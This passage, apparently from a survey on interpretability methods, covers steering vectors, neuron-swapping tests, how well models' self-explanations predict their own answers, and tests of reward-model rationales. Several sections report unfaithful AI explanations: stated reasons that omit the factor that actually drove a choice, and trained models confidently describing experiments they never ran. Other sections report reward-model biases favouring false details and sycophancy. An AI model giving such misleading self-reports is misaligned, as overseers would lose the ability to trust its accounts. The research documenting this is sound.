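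Adding (1, −1) to the state raises x by 2 and lowers n by 1, so steering with the ideal detector also makes the text less formal. Adding (1, 0) raises x and leaves n unchanged. If formal texts are equally common with and without the concept, the difference between average states points along (1, 0). This may be why steering with that difference worked more than twice as well as steering with the linear probe in *AxBench*, although the two methods detected concepts almost equally well. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen apply similar reasoning to autoencoders, which have separate weights for detecting a feature and for reconstructing the state. They treat the reconstruction weights as the feature's direction.

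A direction can also combine several narrower ones, only some of which affect a given output. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. This may be because the general direction mixes factual truth with variation related to agreeing with the user. Both effects are small, since a rise of 0.05 makes the correct answer only about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one.

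A weak push may have no effect, and in *AxBench* a stronger push made responses less relevant to the instruction with every method. A tester should therefore report results for a range of strengths and keep the three ratings separate.

### Swapping the values of neurons

Huang and colleagues' intervention test replaces a neuron's value with its value from another prompt, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose how strong the intervention should be. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the model then gives the other prompt's answer.

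Huang and colleagues used tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places. They ordered the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's labels linked each one to the concept, by how closely its activation tracked words for the concept, or at random. They then replaced a growing share of the neurons in that order, from 1% to all of them.

Neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones on most tasks. Those chosen by labels about numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than those chosen by activation ranking. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect of replacing them all. So neurons that tracked the concept well also tended to have more causal influence, and the labels were a poor guide to both. Huang and colleagues found no task on which replacing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

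They argue that each failed task should lower confidence that a label explains the model's behaviour. That is reasonable if the claim is that the model uses this neuron for this purpose. But claiming that information is present means only that a probe can recover it from the state. A generative test on well-separated inputs is direct evidence for that, even if the model doesn't use the information for the task in question or uses another copy of it.

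Ying and colleagues trained a truth probe on all their data, removed its direction from the model's states, trained another probe, and repeated the process. Each of the first five directions classified statements well on every kind of data, which suggests that the states held several copies of the information. A model that behaves as before after one direction is removed may therefore still be using truth. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes the same point about such removals in general. Before drawing a conclusion, the tester should train a new probe on the altered states to check whether the information is gone.

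## Testing a model's explanation of its own answer

A model's explanation of one answer also implies something about its answers to related inputs. A tester can check this by having an observer predict those answers from the explanation, or by changing the factor the explanation names and asking the model again.

### Simulatability gain

An observer can often predict a model's answer without an explanation, because similar inputs tend to get the same answer. A recognition test therefore needs a baseline. The observer sees the original input, the model's answer and a related input, and predicts the answer to the related input twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The simulatability gain is the difference in accuracy:

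simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A high baseline leaves little room for improvement, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.84, the gain is 0.04 and the normalised gain is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2, which means the explanation has removed a fifth of the observer's errors. The same rise from 0.60 to 0.64 gives a normalised gain of 0.1. A negative value means the observer did worse with the explanation. When the baseline is close to 1, the denominator is tiny and the normalised gain becomes very noisy.

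Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on seven tasks, each with two possible answers. Six tasks use tables of records, for instance to predict diabetes, an employee's resignation or an income above $50,000. The seventh uses computer-generated dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each task had 1,000 pairs of inputs. Taking both members of a pair from existing records avoids impossible cases. An earlier method that edits one attribute at a time produced such a case when they tried it: a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

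Five language models served as observers. The table gives their average accuracy for some of the 18 models:

| Model explained | Without explanation | With explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

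Explanations from all 18 models helped, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weights model, had the highest gain. Gains rose with size among the Qwen 3 models, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the larger commercial models.

The mean normalised gain differed greatly between tasks. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from every Gemma 3 model made the observers' predictions worse, and the normalised gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30%.

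Part of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too many changes. When the explained model gave the same answer to both inputs, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% of the time with it. The other four observers showed the same pattern. An explanation might have this effect just by giving reasons for the original answer, even if those reasons had nothing to do with how the model chose it. A tester should therefore also score a rule that always predicts the original answer.

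### Explanations borrowed from other models

To test whether any plausible explanation would suffice, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models, always using a model that had given the same answer to the original input.

| Models explained | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, borrowed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
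| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were more useful in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which is more than sampling error can explain. But explanations borrowed from other models provided between 88% and 95% of the normalised gain. Some of this shared benefit may be genuine, because different models may decide by similar criteria. Even so, the relevant figure for whether a model has reported something only it could know is the small advantage of its own explanation over a borrowed one, and a normalised gain of 35% is weak evidence.

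One pair of explanations shows where the advantage comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason, while Sonnet stressed that her salary was low and her post junior for someone of her age and education. For a related record, in which the employee had been there longer and had a higher degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's answer for the related record correctly when they had read that model's explanation, and wrongly when they had read the other's.

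Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. A model that reasons in writing before it answers could get this advantage by rereading its reasoning. The Gemma 3 models, which do not reason this way, had the smallest advantage.

### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. The share of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, and was 7.7% for GPT-5.2. These figures include cases that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation, so they overstate how often the explanation caused the error.

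In one dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes can continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the sexes, this explanation implied that the car should again continue, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, and the explanation did not mention sex. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and reversed its choice in the same way.

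Each model answered each version once, so a single reversal could be due to chance. To measure the effect of randomness, the researchers ran two other models repeatedly. An observer who always knew the model's most common answer could have reached a normalised gain of at most 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall has another cause. A tester should still run both versions several times before drawing conclusions about one explanation.

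A recognition test can also leave the cause of a reversal unclear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and explained that this was mainly because she was an executive. It predicted the opposite for a divorced Black woman with the same job. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it left out something that mattered. But the two women differ in both, and only changing one at a time would show which mattered. Across the income task, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did.

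### Test questions written from the explanation

Mayne and colleagues selected related inputs without using the explanations. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had a language model write inputs based on each explanation, as in a generative test. They then scored the explanation by how well a reader could predict the explained model's answers, as in a recognition test.

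In the main example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because, for religious reasons, people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. One question written from this explanation was whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say yes, but it said no.

Readers set aside any question that the explanation does not settle. Two scores describe the rest:

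precision = share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the answer the reader expects

generality = 1 − average similarity between the remaining questions

"Humans do not eat meat" is a more general explanation than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it can be used to answer a wider range of questions. A narrow explanation can score high on precision but low on generality, just as a narrow feature label can have a high hit rate but miss most of the active passages.

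The explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, which Chen and colleagues consider low. This figure is hard to judge without a baseline, since a reader might have predicted many of the answers from general knowledge. To check that precision falls for bad explanations, the researchers forced a model to argue for the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. This is an extreme case, though, so the check does not show that the measure would detect a subtler fault.

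Predicting the answer to a follow-up question can also require facts that the explanation does not include. Mayne and colleagues cite an explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The follow-up question asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a reader has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, so a wrong prediction may reveal nothing about the explanation.

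Chen and colleagues also found that precision was unrelated to how convincing people found an explanation. This also held for models that choose the better of two replies. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of would therefore not necessarily make the explanations more accurate.

### People as observers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used the same set of yes-or-no questions as Chen and colleagues, but also measured observers' accuracy without explanations. The observers were people and two language models of different strengths. The people saw a question, a "robot's" answer and a follow-up question. They guessed the robot's answer to the follow-up, rated their confidence and wrote down how they reached their guess. Hong and Roth told them to predict the robot's answer, not give their own.

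Explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models. The weaker language model gained about 30 points on average and the stronger one about 15. These gains are much larger than those Mayne and colleagues found, but the two sets may not measure the same thing, because observers in Hong and Roth's test could decline to guess. On one kind of follow-up question, the weaker model's accuracy without explanations was 0.405, which is below chance for a yes-or-no question, so declined guesses probably count as errors. If so, some of the gain comes from observers becoming more willing to guess.

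The wording of the follow-up questions also affected the gain. Hong and Roth compared questions written freely by three language models with four controlled kinds of edit: replacing a key term with a related word, changing "all" to "some", reversing an assumption in the question, and adding background facts. With added facts, the stronger model was already right 63% of the time without an explanation, so there was less room for improvement. Replacing a term usually revealed a benefit best for the weaker model, while changing words such as "all" was among the best edits for the stronger one. Testers who each use a different kind of follow-up could therefore reach different conclusions about the same explanations.

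### Highlighted evidence and written reasons

A feature attribution method alters parts of an input, measures how much each alteration affects the model's output, and ranks the input's sentences or words by influence. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, wrote these rankings out as sentences so that an observer could use them in the same way as a model's own explanation.

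They gave three small models a passage and a question about it, then asked another question about the same passage. GPT-5 mini predicted the second answer with and without an explanation of the first. The table shows the gain in the percentage of predictions that matched the model's answer exactly:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
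| Most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words, in a template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| The model's reason, given after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The reason a model gave after answering was much less useful than a quotation of the sentence that had most influenced its answer. Rewording the evidence removed most of its value, so fluent wording did not help.

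Step-by-step reasoning was the most useful explanation, but much of its benefit was not specific to the model that wrote it. Llama's reasoning raised the exact-match rate by 24.0 points when the observer predicted Llama, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models. The reasoning probably helped the observer understand the passage or see when it didn't contain the answer. In one case, the question was when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, but the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. The reasoning described this mismatch, and the observer then correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

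Other studies did not find this advantage for step-by-step reasoning. On Hong and Roth's yes-or-no questions, it was no better than a reason given after the answer. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' reasoning helped observers less than the explanations shown to users. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the relevant factors may have been harder to find in the reasoning.

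### Editing the input to test a stated reason

A generative test of a self-explanation needs at least two edits to the prompt. One changes the factor that the model named, and the answer should change if that factor was decisive. The other changes only something the model did not mention, which should have little effect. The tester runs each edit in a new conversation, because an earlier answer in the same conversation may make the model's next answer more consistent with it. The tester also runs each version many times to separate a real effect from random variation.

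*Would this change your answer?* includes a case in which the second kind of edit exposed a wrong reason. The researchers asked a model to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, although the show was just as popular as before.

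### Asking the model to write the edit

The tester can also ask the model for an edit to the input that would change its answer, called a self-generated counterfactual. For example, if a model has predicted a high risk of heart disease, its counterfactual might be that it would have predicted a low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. The tester can then run the model on the edited input to check whether this is true.

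*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such edits are valid, meaning the model's answer changes as predicted, and minimal, meaning no smaller edit would have changed it.

Minimality is usually impossible to measure because a sentence can be edited in endless ways. The researchers therefore used three tasks with few possible inputs. The models predicted income from age and education, house prices from area and numbers of rooms and floors, and heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each task has fewer than 2,000 input combinations, so the researchers could record a model's answer to every one and look up the smallest edit that changes the answer.

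They define the size of an edit as the average change across the attributes, with each change expressed as a fraction of that attribute's range:

d(x, x′) = (1 / p) × Σ |x_k − x′_k| / range_k

Here p is the number of attributes, and x_k and x′_k are the values of attribute k before and after the edit. The excess distance is d for the model's edit minus d for the smallest edit that works.

Suppose a model predicts that a house of 5,000 square feet with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors costs less than $1.5 million, and the smallest edit that changes this answer is to raise the area to 6,000. The area can vary by 9,500 square feet, so the size of this edit is ¼ × 1,000 / 9,500, or about 0.03. If the model's edit is instead the largest possible house, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the size is 0.59. That edit is valid, but its excess distance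 is 0.56.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They first asked for any edit that would change the answer, then separately for the smallest one. The table averages the results over the seven models:

| Task | Request | Valid edits | Excess distance of valid edits | Smallest possible edit found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | any edit | 97% | 0.13 | 9% |
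| Income | smallest edit | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | any edit | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| House prices | smallest edit | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | any edit | 98% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| Heart disease | smallest edit | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

When the models could make any edit, their edits almost always changed their answer but altered far more of the input than necessary. When asked for the smallest edit, they usually changed too little, and the answer stayed the same. The low excess distances in those rows cover only the minority of edits that worked, and these often worked because the original input was already close to the point where the answer changes.

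### Why a large edit shows little

A large edit passes easily because writing one takes no knowledge of the model. When o3 could choose any edit, all of its edits were valid. In the house-price task, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time when the target was a price above $1.5 million. Anyone could guess that a model would predict a high price for that house. A rule that sets every attribute to its most expensive value, without using any explanation, would score about as well.

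A large edit is also consistent with many explanations of the original answer. If area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors all change at once, any of them could be responsible for the new answer. A small valid edit narrows the possibilities because it identifies a difference that is enough by itself to change the answer, and it shows roughly where that change occurs.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues looked for reasons why the small edits fail. Unstable answers were not the main reason, since 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Arithmetic was not the whole problem either, since o3 always identified which of four possible inputs was closest to the original, though several other models did so only 58% to 72% of the time.

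A more likely cause is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 samples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 70B and found none in which it considered what its own answer to the edited input would be. The model wrote as though another model would make the decision. Instructing the model to predict its own answer to at least five candidate edits raised validity only from 21% to 23%, and many of the predictions seemed wrong.

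All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the tasks were very simple, and o3 did not clearly outperform older models on all three. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in three classification tasks with models of up to 70 billion parameters. The models' explanations mostly agreed with human judgement, but the edits they proposed did not always change their predictions.

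### Training models on the results of real edits

If models are poor at predicting their own behaviour, the results of actual prompt edits could serve as training data. *Would this change your answer?* collects such results automatically. A language model looks for unexpected behaviour in another model's responses to users, and an agent then tests possible causes by editing the prompt.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a short function named randomNum, with parameters called "max" and "min". It said the function returns values from 2 to 9 for the inputs 10 and 2, but the true range is 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made it in only 1 of 30, so the names evidently caused most of the mistakes.

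Each experiment becomes a yes-or-no question about whether an edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer is "yes" if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was at most 15 points. The test leaves out edits with effects in between. The "no" questions are hard to spot because each one comes from an idea the agent thought worth testing.

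The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer such questions about their own responses, on roughly 37,000 and 40,000 examples respectively. Both improved substantially on new cases, including conversations from a different source. They became about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without special training.

This improvement did not depend on privileged self-knowledge. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on data about themselves and on the same amount of data about the other model. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Mayne, Kang and colleagues had found a small advantage for a model's own explanations, but they compared explanations from larger models without this training. The results do not directly conflict, but they give little reason to expect a large advantage.

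The study also tested Opus 4.8 with three tools that give access to a model's activations, one of which lists active autoencoder features with their labels. Opus 4.8 did no better with these tools than when it read only the conversation. The tools' output often described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever indicated that one caused the other.

### Help for weak observers, harm for strong ones

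The same researchers also trained the two Qwen models to explain their behaviour in their own words. The training examples were reports that listed causes, each with an edit and its measured effect. As a test, five language models, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, answered the yes-or-no questions with and without the explanations. Explanations from the Qwen models without this training did not help. Explanations from the trained models helped the weaker of the five models but made the stronger ones less accurate.

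The same explanations can help weak observers and hurt strong ones. Suppose an observer who follows the explanations exactly is right 70% of the time. An observer who is right 60% of the time without them gains ten percentage points by following them, while one who is right 80% of the time loses ten. Strong observers could avoid the loss if they knew which explanations to ignore. But the trained models wrote confident reports about specific edits without running any experiments, and the details were often wrong.

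A separate test used planted hints, such as a user's opinion about who is in the wrong in a dispute. The researchers asked each model why it had given its answer and checked whether it mentioned the hint. After training, Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer and in 82% of those where it had not, so it had learned to give this kind of explanation without learning when it was true. Qwen3.5-397B did better, giving this explanation in 61% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 31% of those where it had not.

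Other studies also found that explanations helped stronger observers less, but did not harm them. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, and raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger observer, from 79.4% to 84.2%. Their normalised gains are 34% and 23%, so Gemini's higher baseline does not fully account for its smaller gain. Because the gain depends on both the explanation and the observer, the tester should name both when reporting it.

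### Reconciling the positive and negative results

The studies set different requirements for an explanation. Suppose a model's explanation is that high blood pressure raised its estimate of a patient's risk. An observer can then predict that a lower reading makes a positive answer less likely, which is enough for a simulatability gain. To write a minimal edit, the model has to identify the exact reading at which its answer changes. A model's explanations could therefore help observers predict its answers even if the model cannot locate its own decision boundary.

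The choice of cases also matters. Mayne, Kang and colleagues mostly used ordinary decisions about records with at most 13 attributes, where an explanation can cover the main factors in a few sentences. *Would this change your answer?* selected unexpected behaviour in long conversations with many possible causes. The gains of 11% to 37% are good evidence that self-explanations help with the simpler decisions, but much weaker evidence that they help with an odd mistake in a long conversation, where untrained models' explanations gave observers no help.

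Differences between the models also make the comparison harder. The models that failed to find small edits were older than most of those whose explanations helped observers, and none of these studies measured both abilities on the same inputs. Heart disease prediction would suit measuring both, since both teams led by Mayne used it. A tester could ask one model for an explanation and a minimal edit for each patient, measure how much the explanation helps an observer, and run the model on the edited input.

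## Testing the reasons given for a reward model's preferences

A scalar reward model outputs only a score, so another model or a person has to supply the reasons for it. A generative reward model supplies its own reasons by writing a comparison of two answers before it picks the better one. Generative testing is easy with a scalar model because even a small effect of an edit can be measured in the score. Most work on generative reward models checks whether the written reasons are good instead of testing them this way.

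A good reason for preferring an answer is not always the reason a model prefers it. In an example from He and colleagues, the prompt was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. The reward model gave a score of 4.812 to an answer that worked through several steps and ended with v = 24, and 2.391 to a bare "v = 4". Both answers are wrong, since the correct value is −1. But the rationale "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process" describes the reward model well, because adding steps to the bare answer raised its score by 1.312 and removing them from the other answer lowered its score by 3.586.

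### How RewardExplainer tests a reason

RewardExplainer is a language model that He and colleagues trained to write reasons for a scalar reward model's preferences. They test each reason as follows:

1. They take two answers to the same prompt, with the scores that the reward model gave them.
2. The explainer reads both answers and writes three reasons why one scored higher.
3. Another language model looks for the stated behaviour in each answer and copies out short phrases that show it. The procedure discards a reason unless the behaviour is clearly present in the higher-scored answer and absent or much weaker in the other.
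4. An editor, GPT-5-mini, adds the behaviour to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored one. It works around the copied phrases and leaves everything else alone, including mistakes.
5. The reward model scores both edited answers.

The addition succeeds if it raises the score at all, and the removal succeeds if it lowers the score at all. For the answers about the cheetah, elephant and rabbit, adding bullet points or labels raised the lower score by 1.211, and removing them cut the higher score by 0.781, so both changes succeeded for that reason.

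In the recognition test, a judge picks the answer that fits the reason better or declares a tie. A tie never counts as correct, so a judge that guessed would score at most 50%.

### Reasons that predict the preference but fail the edits

He and colleagues compared their explainer with two other sources of reasons. One is GPT-4o, which writes reasons directly. The other is an earlier method called Contrastive Explanations, which has a fixed list of broad attributes. GPT-4o chose three of these for each pair. The table gives results for a reward model called FsfairX, with 300 pairs and three reasons for each:

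| Source of the reasons | Predicts the preference | Addition succeeds | Removal succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Explanations | 74.47% | 27.44% | 28.33% | 21.05% |
| GPT-4o | 74.56% | 45.64% | 43.51% | 35.57% |
| RewardExplainer (Qwen3-4B), trained only on GPT-4o's reasons | 73.56% | 45.00% | 42.46% | 32.33% |
| RewardExplainer (Qwen3-4B), also trained on edit results | 91.56% | 65.33% | 58.55% | 48.44% |

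Contrastive Explanations and GPT-4o do almost equally well on prediction, but GPT-4o's reasons succeed in both directions far more often. Tests on two other reward models gave similar results. One likely cause is that two answers usually differ in several ways. If the higher-scored answer is longer, tidier and more accurate, a reason that names any one of these differences will lead the judge to pick that answer. Only an edit can test whether the named difference affects the score.

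If each edit moved the score up or down at random, independently of the other, a reason would succeed in both directions 25% of the time. Contrastive Explanations is below that rate and GPT-4o is about ten points above it. But the correct chance rate depends on how He and colleagues count the reasons they discard before editing. They define the success rates over "all valid mechanisms", which suggests that they exclude discarded reasons. However, discarded reasons seem to count as failures, because the fully trained explainer's published rates of 65.33% and 48.44% correspond to 588 and 436 out of 900, the total number of reasons written.

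This lowers the success rate expected by chance. If the procedure discarded a quarter of the reasons, random changes would succeed in both directions 0.75 × 25%, or about 19%, of the time. The low success rates for single edits suggest that many reasons never led to an edit. With random changes, half of all additions would succeed, so it would be odd if adding a merit failed to raise the score 73% of the time.

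The editing rules also make broad attributes more likely to fail the test. The editor must not correct mistakes or add new facts, so it can hardly add an attribute such as correctness to a wrong answer. Such a failure is due to the rules and not the reward model, just as a writer's inability to draw "white areas" is little evidence about a neuron.

Untargeted edits would give a better baseline than coin flips. He and colleagues made such edits to 50 pairs, but used them to compare the quality of the rewriting. Scoring them with the reward model would show how often an untargeted edit succeeds in both directions.

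### Training on the results of edits

He and colleagues trained the explainer in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate GPT-4o's reasons for 4,825 pairs. In the second, it wrote several candidate reasons for each of 4,000 more pairs, and an editor tested them all. Reasons that succeeded in both directions became preferred examples, and an equal number of the others became rejected examples. Training on these examples made the explainer more likely to write reasons like the preferred ones.

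For the Qwen3-4B explainer on FsfairX, the second stage raised success in both directions from 32.33% to 48.44%. Across three reward models and three explainers, the final success rates ranged from 38% to 48%, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. The result varied by less than two points across three training runs with different random seeds.

Prediction accuracy also rose, from 73.56% to 91.56%, although the training data came from edits. A reason can succeed only if it first passes a check that it distinguishes the two answers, so the training also favoured reasons that pass. Some of the gain in the generative test may therefore come from fewer reasons being discarded. Dividing the rate of success in both directions by prediction accuracy roughly corrects for this, giving 44% before the second stage and 53% after it. This assumes that the reasons that predict the preference are the same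 ones that reach the editor, which is only approximately true. The explainer still seems to have improved, but by less than the increase in the raw success rate.

The explainer may also have learned patterns specific to the models that made the edits. GPT-5.4-mini made the edits for training and GPT-5-mini made those for the test. If both improve an answer in the same unintended way when they add a certain behaviour, the explainer will learn to name that behaviour. Testing on edits made by another developer's model would be a better check.

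He and colleagues also used the reasons to correct the reward models. They found pairs where a reward model disagreed with people, and kept the reasons that succeeded in both directions. For RM-Mistral-7B, these pointed to six possible biases, including padding and polished wording. They then rewrote rejected answers to include each bias, and trained the reward models to still prefer the better answer. On a benchmark of misleading answers, FsfairX improved from 70.2% to 77.8%. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 74.8%, so only about three points of the gain are specific to the reasons. The advantage over ordinary data was 2.5 points for RM-Mistral-7B and 0.4 for the third reward model.

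### Edits that change more than the stated reason

The main threat to these tests is that an edit may also change something else that affects the score. In another example, the prompt was how many legs a MacBook has, and the lower-scoring answer was four. One reason given for the other answer's higher score was that it clarifies the context to avoid misunderstanding. Adding such a clarification to the false answer raised its score by 5.562, but removing it from the correct answer lowered that score by only 0.328. A clarification about MacBooks and legs is hard to add without contradicting the false statement, so much of the 5.562 increase may be due to improved accuracy.

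Suppose that the stated behaviour raises the score by e, and that the editor also polishes every answer it touches, which raises the score by g. The measured changes are then

addition: e + g

removal: −e + g

Suppose the behaviour itself raises the score by e = 0.3 and the editor's polish raises it by g = 0.5. Adding the behaviour then raises the score by 0.8, but removing it also raises the score, by 0.2, so a correct reason fails the removal test. If e = 0, the addition succeeds because of the polish alone, but the removal fails. Requiring both edits to succeed therefore stops a wrong reason from passing just because the editor polishes everything. A wrong reason can still pass if the side effect changes direction with the edit. For example, if adding the behaviour also makes an answer clearer and removing it makes the answer clumsier, both edits can succeed even though e = 0.

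Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for polish by rewriting twice. They compare the first rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, and never with the original. For an answer y that starts out with the attribute, the estimated effect is

effect = R(y without the attribute, then with it again) − R(y without the attribute)

where R is the reward. For an answer that starts out without the attribute, the order is reversed. Averaging over many answers gives the attribute's average effect on the reward.

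They tested the method on an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, and used GPT-4o to rewrite them and FsfairX to score them. GPT-4o corrects typos even when the instruction is to change nothing else. One review went through these versions:

| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
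| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some" | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some" | yes | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as though the vowel lowered the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives zero, because neither has typos. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

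The correction is exact only if the editor's unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the reward adds to the effect of the attribute. The first assumption fails when changing the attribute tends to change something else too. For example, an editor asked to make answers more helpful will often lengthen them, and one asked to make them less helpful will shorten them. The edit that made the answer about flying cattle both more direct and more accurate has the same problem. A second rewrite that removed the new opening would also make the answer less accurate, so double rewriting would still count the effect of accuracy as an effect of directness.

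Such corrections can change conclusions about known biases. When a tester compares the average rewards of long and short answers, reward models appear to favour length strongly. Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects with double rewriting, and suggested that length bias may be mostly an artefact of the simple comparison. But in the more recent *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length persist, along with sycophancy (favouring answers that agree with the user) and overconfidence. The size of the length effect may depend on the model as well as on the method.

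### An automated search for biases

The tests described so far start with a pair of scored answers. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, look for general statements about what a reward model favours. They count an attribute as a bias if it meets two conditions:

- adding it raises the reward on average;
- a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the attribute less than half the time.

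A language model first reads sampled answers with their rewards and proposes attributes that seem more common in the better-scored ones. A rewriter then produces two versions of each answer, one with the attribute and one without. Because both versions are rewrites, any polish the rewriter always adds cancels out, much as in *RATE*. The search keeps the attributes that best combine high reward with low approval from the judge. A language model then generates variations on them, and the process repeats.

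The target was Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which led a major benchmark at the time. The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases from seven of them. Wang and colleagues then tested the candidates on new prompts with rewriters from three developers. Ten of the 17 held up for both the reward model and the judge.

The most surprising candidate was that the model rewards extra spaces between words. The search arrived at it in four steps:

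| Proposed attribute | Average change in reward | Judge prefers the version with it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first idea, that the reward model prefers typos, came from a single sampled answer with a typo. Rewriting answers showed that typos lower the reward, so a tester who used only the recorded answers could have wrongly reported that typos raise it. The preference for extra spaces appeared in most, but not all, conversational topics.

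An attribute that passes a generative test does affect the score, but a broader attribute may explain the effect better. For questions about invented events, for example, the search produced the explanation that the model rewards a brief quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference and wrote their own explanation, that the model rewards specific false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, while the judge preferred the responses containing them only 16% of the time.

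Whether a rationale such as "uses bullet points" is right can also depend on the kind of prompt. On a broad mixture of prompts, the reward model favoured only one of seven formatting habits, bold text. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists.

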